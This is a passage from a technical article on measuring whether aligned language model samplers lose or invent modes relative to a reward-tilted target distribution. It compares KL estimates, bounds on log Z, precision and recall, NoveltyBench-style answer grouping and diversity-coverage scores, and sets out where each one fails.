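When g is q, the estimate equals log n minus the entropy of the normalised weights, so it cannot exceed log n. With 1,000 texts the maximum is 6.9, even if the sampler has dropped a mode completely and the true value is infinite. Reverse KL has a similar problem because it also needs Z. In the batches that miss the mode, the estimate of Z is a quarter too low, and reverse KL is estimated as 0 instead of 0.29.

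Drawing from the base model is safer, since it can produce every text that the target can. The weights are then exp(r(x)/β). But this works badly when the base model rarely produces the texts the target favors, or when β is small. Zhao and colleagues used a small story-writing model and a target restricted to stories that a classifier rated more than 99% likely to be toxic. Importance weighting from the base model generally found no such stories. With a reward model and β = 0.05, a text that scores 0.5 above the others gets e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times their weight, so one or two texts can determine the whole estimate.

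### Bounds from both sides

One check is to bound log Z from above and below. If we estimate Z as the mean weight in each of many batches, the average logarithm of these estimates is at most log Z. For the upper bound, Zhao and colleagues replace one text in each batch with an exact sample from the target, which makes the average logarithm at least log Z. They extend both bounds to sequential Monte Carlo, which usually needs far fewer texts if it can predict well which unfinished texts are promising.

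In the example with the neglected mode, the lower bound is about 0.25 below log Z and the upper bound is about 0.62 above it. The gap shows a problem that isn't visible in the sampler's own texts. However, the upper bound holds only on average over target samples. A single target sample has a three-in-four chance of coming from a mode the sampler kept, in which case there would usually be no visible gap.

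Getting exact samples from the target distribution is often the main obstacle. If the highest possible reward is known, we can draw texts from the base model and keep each one with probability exp((r(x) − r_max)/β). For a pass/fail reward, this keeps every passing text and a small share of the failing ones. For the toxic stories, this filtering could take hundreds of thousands of draws. Exact samples are easier to get for some tasks. To test methods for filling in the start of a text, Zhao and colleagues had the base model write 25 tokens and treated the last ten as given. The first 15 are then an exact sample of what should precede those ten.

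They used these tools to compare PPO, which minimises reverse KL, with distributional policy gradients, which minimise forward KL, and with their own method, contrastive twist learning. The target was a milder version of the toxic-story task.

| Method | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.98 | 1.32 |
| Distributional policy gradients | 1.09 | 1.12 |
| Contrastive twist learning | 1.11 | 1.07 |

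PPO is the best of the three by reverse KL and the worst by forward KL. These numbers can't tell us whether PPO lost a mode, though, because forward KL over texts has two parts:

KL over texts = KL over modes + average KL within modes

The second part is an average weighted by the target's probabilities for the modes. A sampler could give every mode the right share and still have a high forward KL because its wording differs from the target's. A low forward KL is more informative because it limits both parts, but it has to be very low. Even with a forward KL of 1.07, a mode with 10% of the target's probability could have a probability of only about one in a million under the sampler.

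### Precision and recall for text

With target samples, we can also compare texts without knowing any probabilities. Le Bronnec and colleagues adapted precision and recall from image generation to do this:

1. Draw 4,000 reference texts and 4,000 texts from the sampler.
2. Convert each text to a vector using the last layer of GPT-2 Large, then reduce the vectors to the directions that hold 90% of their variation.
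3. Draw a ball around each reference vector that just reaches its fourth-nearest neighbour among the reference vectors. Together, the balls form the reference region. Build the sampler's region from its own vectors in the same way.
4. Precision is the share of the sampler's texts inside the reference region, and recall is the share of the reference texts inside the sampler's region.

Low precision suggests spurious modes, and low recall suggests missing ones. Reporting both is better than reporting a single score, in which the two errors can cancel out.

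But recall measures whether the sampler reaches a region, not how often. Suppose a well-separated mode holds 10% of the target, so about 400 reference texts belong to it, but only one of the sampler's 4,000 texts does. That text's fourth-nearest neighbour is in another mode, so its ball is wide enough to contain the whole neglected mode, and recall counts all 400 reference texts as covered. A stray text's ball can even reach modes the sampler never produces, and Le Bronnec and colleagues acknowledge that outliers may distort the measure. One odd reference text can likewise distort precision by making a spurious mode look acceptable.

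Both measures also depend on the number of neighbours, k, because a larger k widens the balls and pushes the values toward 1. Le Bronnec and colleagues chose k = 4 partly because it separated two models clearly. A recall of 0.8 therefore doesn't mean that the sampler covers 80% of the target. The scores also vary with the encoder. When they replaced GPT-2 Large with other encoders, the correlation between the new scores and the originals ranged from 0.67 to 0.99, and was highest for GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the same model.

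The meaning of a recall score depends on the reference set. Chat models had lower recall than their pretrained versions when the reference was ordinary web text. This shows that they cover less of the range of web text, but developers don't train chat models to reproduce web text, so the lower recall isn't direct evidence about coverage of a reward-tilted target. For a pass/fail reward with β near zero, the base model's passing answers would be a suitable reference, because they are almost exact samples from the target. As with distinct-n and self-BLEU, it would be best to calculate recall separately for each prompt.

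### Grouping answers by meaning

A more direct approach is to group equivalent answers and count the groups. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) calls two answers functionally equivalent unless a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. For example, two stories with the same plot but different character names are equivalent.

The score distinct_k is the number of groups of matching answers among k answers. Despite the similar name, it has little in common with distinct-n. A program takes the answers one at a time and uses a classifier to compare each with a random member of every existing group. The answer joins the first group that matches, or starts a new one if none does. The classifier was trained on 1,000 of 1,100 labelled pairs of answers.

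The classifier's mistakes can change this count a lot. Zhang and colleagues give its accuracy as 79% in the main text and 71% in an appendix. If it misjudged about 20% of pairs, independently and in both directions, ten answers with the same meaning would form about two groups on average, and ten with different meanings would form only about 5.5. Comparisons between models are probably more reliable than the counts themselves.

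The groups also depend on what someone wants to know. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) argues that diversity has meaning only in context, and that the people affected should say which differences matter. It uses the example of a love story about a nurse, and tracks the nurse's gender and whether the couple is same-sex. Someone who grouped these stories by plot could miss a complete loss of male nurses.

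Even a perfect grouping of outputs doesn't show coverage without a target distribution to compare it with. When asked to roll an imaginary 20-sided die five times, GPT-4o gave 14, 17, 15, 17 and 13. Four different numbers is normal, since five rolls of a fair die give 4.5 on average. But all five results lie between 13 and 17, and five rolls of a fair die fall within a span of five numbers only about 1% of the time. We can see the problem because we know that a fair die gives each number equal probability. Zhang and colleagues chose this example as an illustration, though, and five rolls are too few to estimate the model's distribution.

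Human answers can partly substitute for a target distribution. Eight of the researchers answered 100 of the prompts, and their answers fell into more groups than those of most models. This suggests that the models leave out valid answers, but a sample of eight people from one institution is too narrow to establish how often each answer should occur.

If base-model samples are available, we can estimate the target's proportions directly. We group the base model's answers and give each answer the weight exp(r(x)/β). A group's share of the total weight estimates its probability under the target, and we can compare this with its share of the sampler's answers. This detects both missing and spurious modes and doesn't require the sampler's probabilities. It does require enough samples, because the standard error for a 10% mode is about one percentage point with 1,000 draws but nearly seven with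 20. Cov@16, the count of solution methods discussed earlier, uses the same kind of grouping but doesn't compare proportions.

### Checking answers for validity

A model can also produce many groups by giving bad answers. On NoveltyBench, ten answers from Llama 3.2 1B fell into 6.7 groups on average, compared with 2.9 for GPT-4o, but GPT-4o scored higher on a combined measure of novelty and quality.

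*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score called diversity coverage that takes validity into account. The score is the total quality of all the different answers, divided by the highest total possible for that number of answers. If a question has a fixed list of valid answers, the score is the share of the list that the model finds, assuming it gives enough answers. For open-ended questions, a reward model rates quality and the NoveltyBench classifier removes duplicates.

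Diversity coverage gives partial credit to poor answers to open-ended questions. On one set of real user requests, with 50 answers sampled for each, OLMo-2 1B averaged 42.6 different answers with an average quality of 3.0 out of 10, while GPT-5.4 averaged 27.0 with an average quality of 4.7. OLMo-2 still had higher diversity coverage, 23.8% to 21.1%. A reward-tilted target might give many of OLMo-2's extra answers almost no probability, in which case spurious modes would be raising its score.

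The score also ignores frequency, since an answer counts once whether the model gives it once or 40 times. And in their main experiments, Liu and colleagues ask models to list every answer they can, so the answers aren't independent draws. A model that says Tuesday almost every time someone asks for a random day can still list all seven days, so it would get perfect diversity coverage despite covering a uniform target very poorly. The score is therefore useful for finding out which answers a model can give, but not how often a user will get each one.

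### When the list of valid answers is incomplete

Suppose a question has ten equally good answers but the checker's list contains only eight. One sampler gives all ten equally often, and another gives only the eight on the list. Both cover 100% of the list. The checker marks a fifth of the first sampler's answers as invalid and none of the second's, so the sampler that has lost two modes scores better.

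An incomplete list of valid answers makes the missing ones look spurious and hides their loss. Exact string matching makes this worse, because a valid answer with an unlisted spelling counts as wrong. The risk is greatest when someone builds the list from the aligned model's own outputs, since the list will lack the answers the model has lost. Adding answers from the base model, other models and people reduces this risk.

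If the list comes from independent samples of the target, the Good-Turing estimate gives the approximate total probability of the groups it misses. The estimate is the number of groups seen exactly once divided by the number of samples. If 40 groups appear exactly once among 1,000 samples, the missing groups account for about 4% of the target's probability. No such estimate is possible for answers that a person or a model simply listed.

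The table compares these measurements, assuming enough samples and reliable judges.

| Measurement | What it needs besides outputs | Missing modes | Spurious modes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct-n, self-BLEU, embedding spread | Nothing, or an encoder | No | No |
| Forward KL | Target samples or weighted draws; probabilities under p and q | Yes | Weakly |
| Reverse KL | Probabilities under p and q | Weakly | Yes |
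| Precision | Target samples, encoder, k | No | Yes |
| Recall | Target samples, encoder, k | Only if almost never produced | No |
| Number of groups | A judge of equivalence | No | No |
| Share of a fixed answer list found | A complete list | Only if never produced | No |
| Group shares compared with the target's | Target samples or weighted draws; a judge of equivalence | Yes | Yes |

### What the cheap scores are still good for

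Distinct-n, self-BLEU and embedding spread remain useful for finding near-duplicate outputs. If self-BLEU is close to 1 for a few dozen answers to one prompt, or their mean pairwise embedding distance is close to zero compared with that of unrelated texts, a person should spend a few minutes reading the answers to see whether the model is repeating itself. Whether repetition is a fault depends on the prompt.

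The scores can also help developers compare runs, as long as the prompts, the number and length of the answers, and the scoring settings are the same. For example, a developer could compute them at every checkpoint during training and run a slower test when one drops suddenly, though a steady score doesn't make the slower test unnecessary. Generating 4,000 texts with a 7-billion-parameter model took Le Bronnec and colleagues about five hours on two GPUs, so few developers would want to measure recall at every checkpoint. In their experiment with Wikipedia-style biographies, recall correlated with self-BLEU and distinct-4, which is some support for using these scores to decide when to measure recall.

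Distinct-n and self-BLEU measure variety of wording fairly directly, so they can support claims about style when a developer wants that variety. If a company's chatbot opens every reply with the same phrase, the company can use distinct-n across replies to check whether a new version repeats itself less. Self-BLEU can show whether a model's product descriptions share fewer stock phrases than before.
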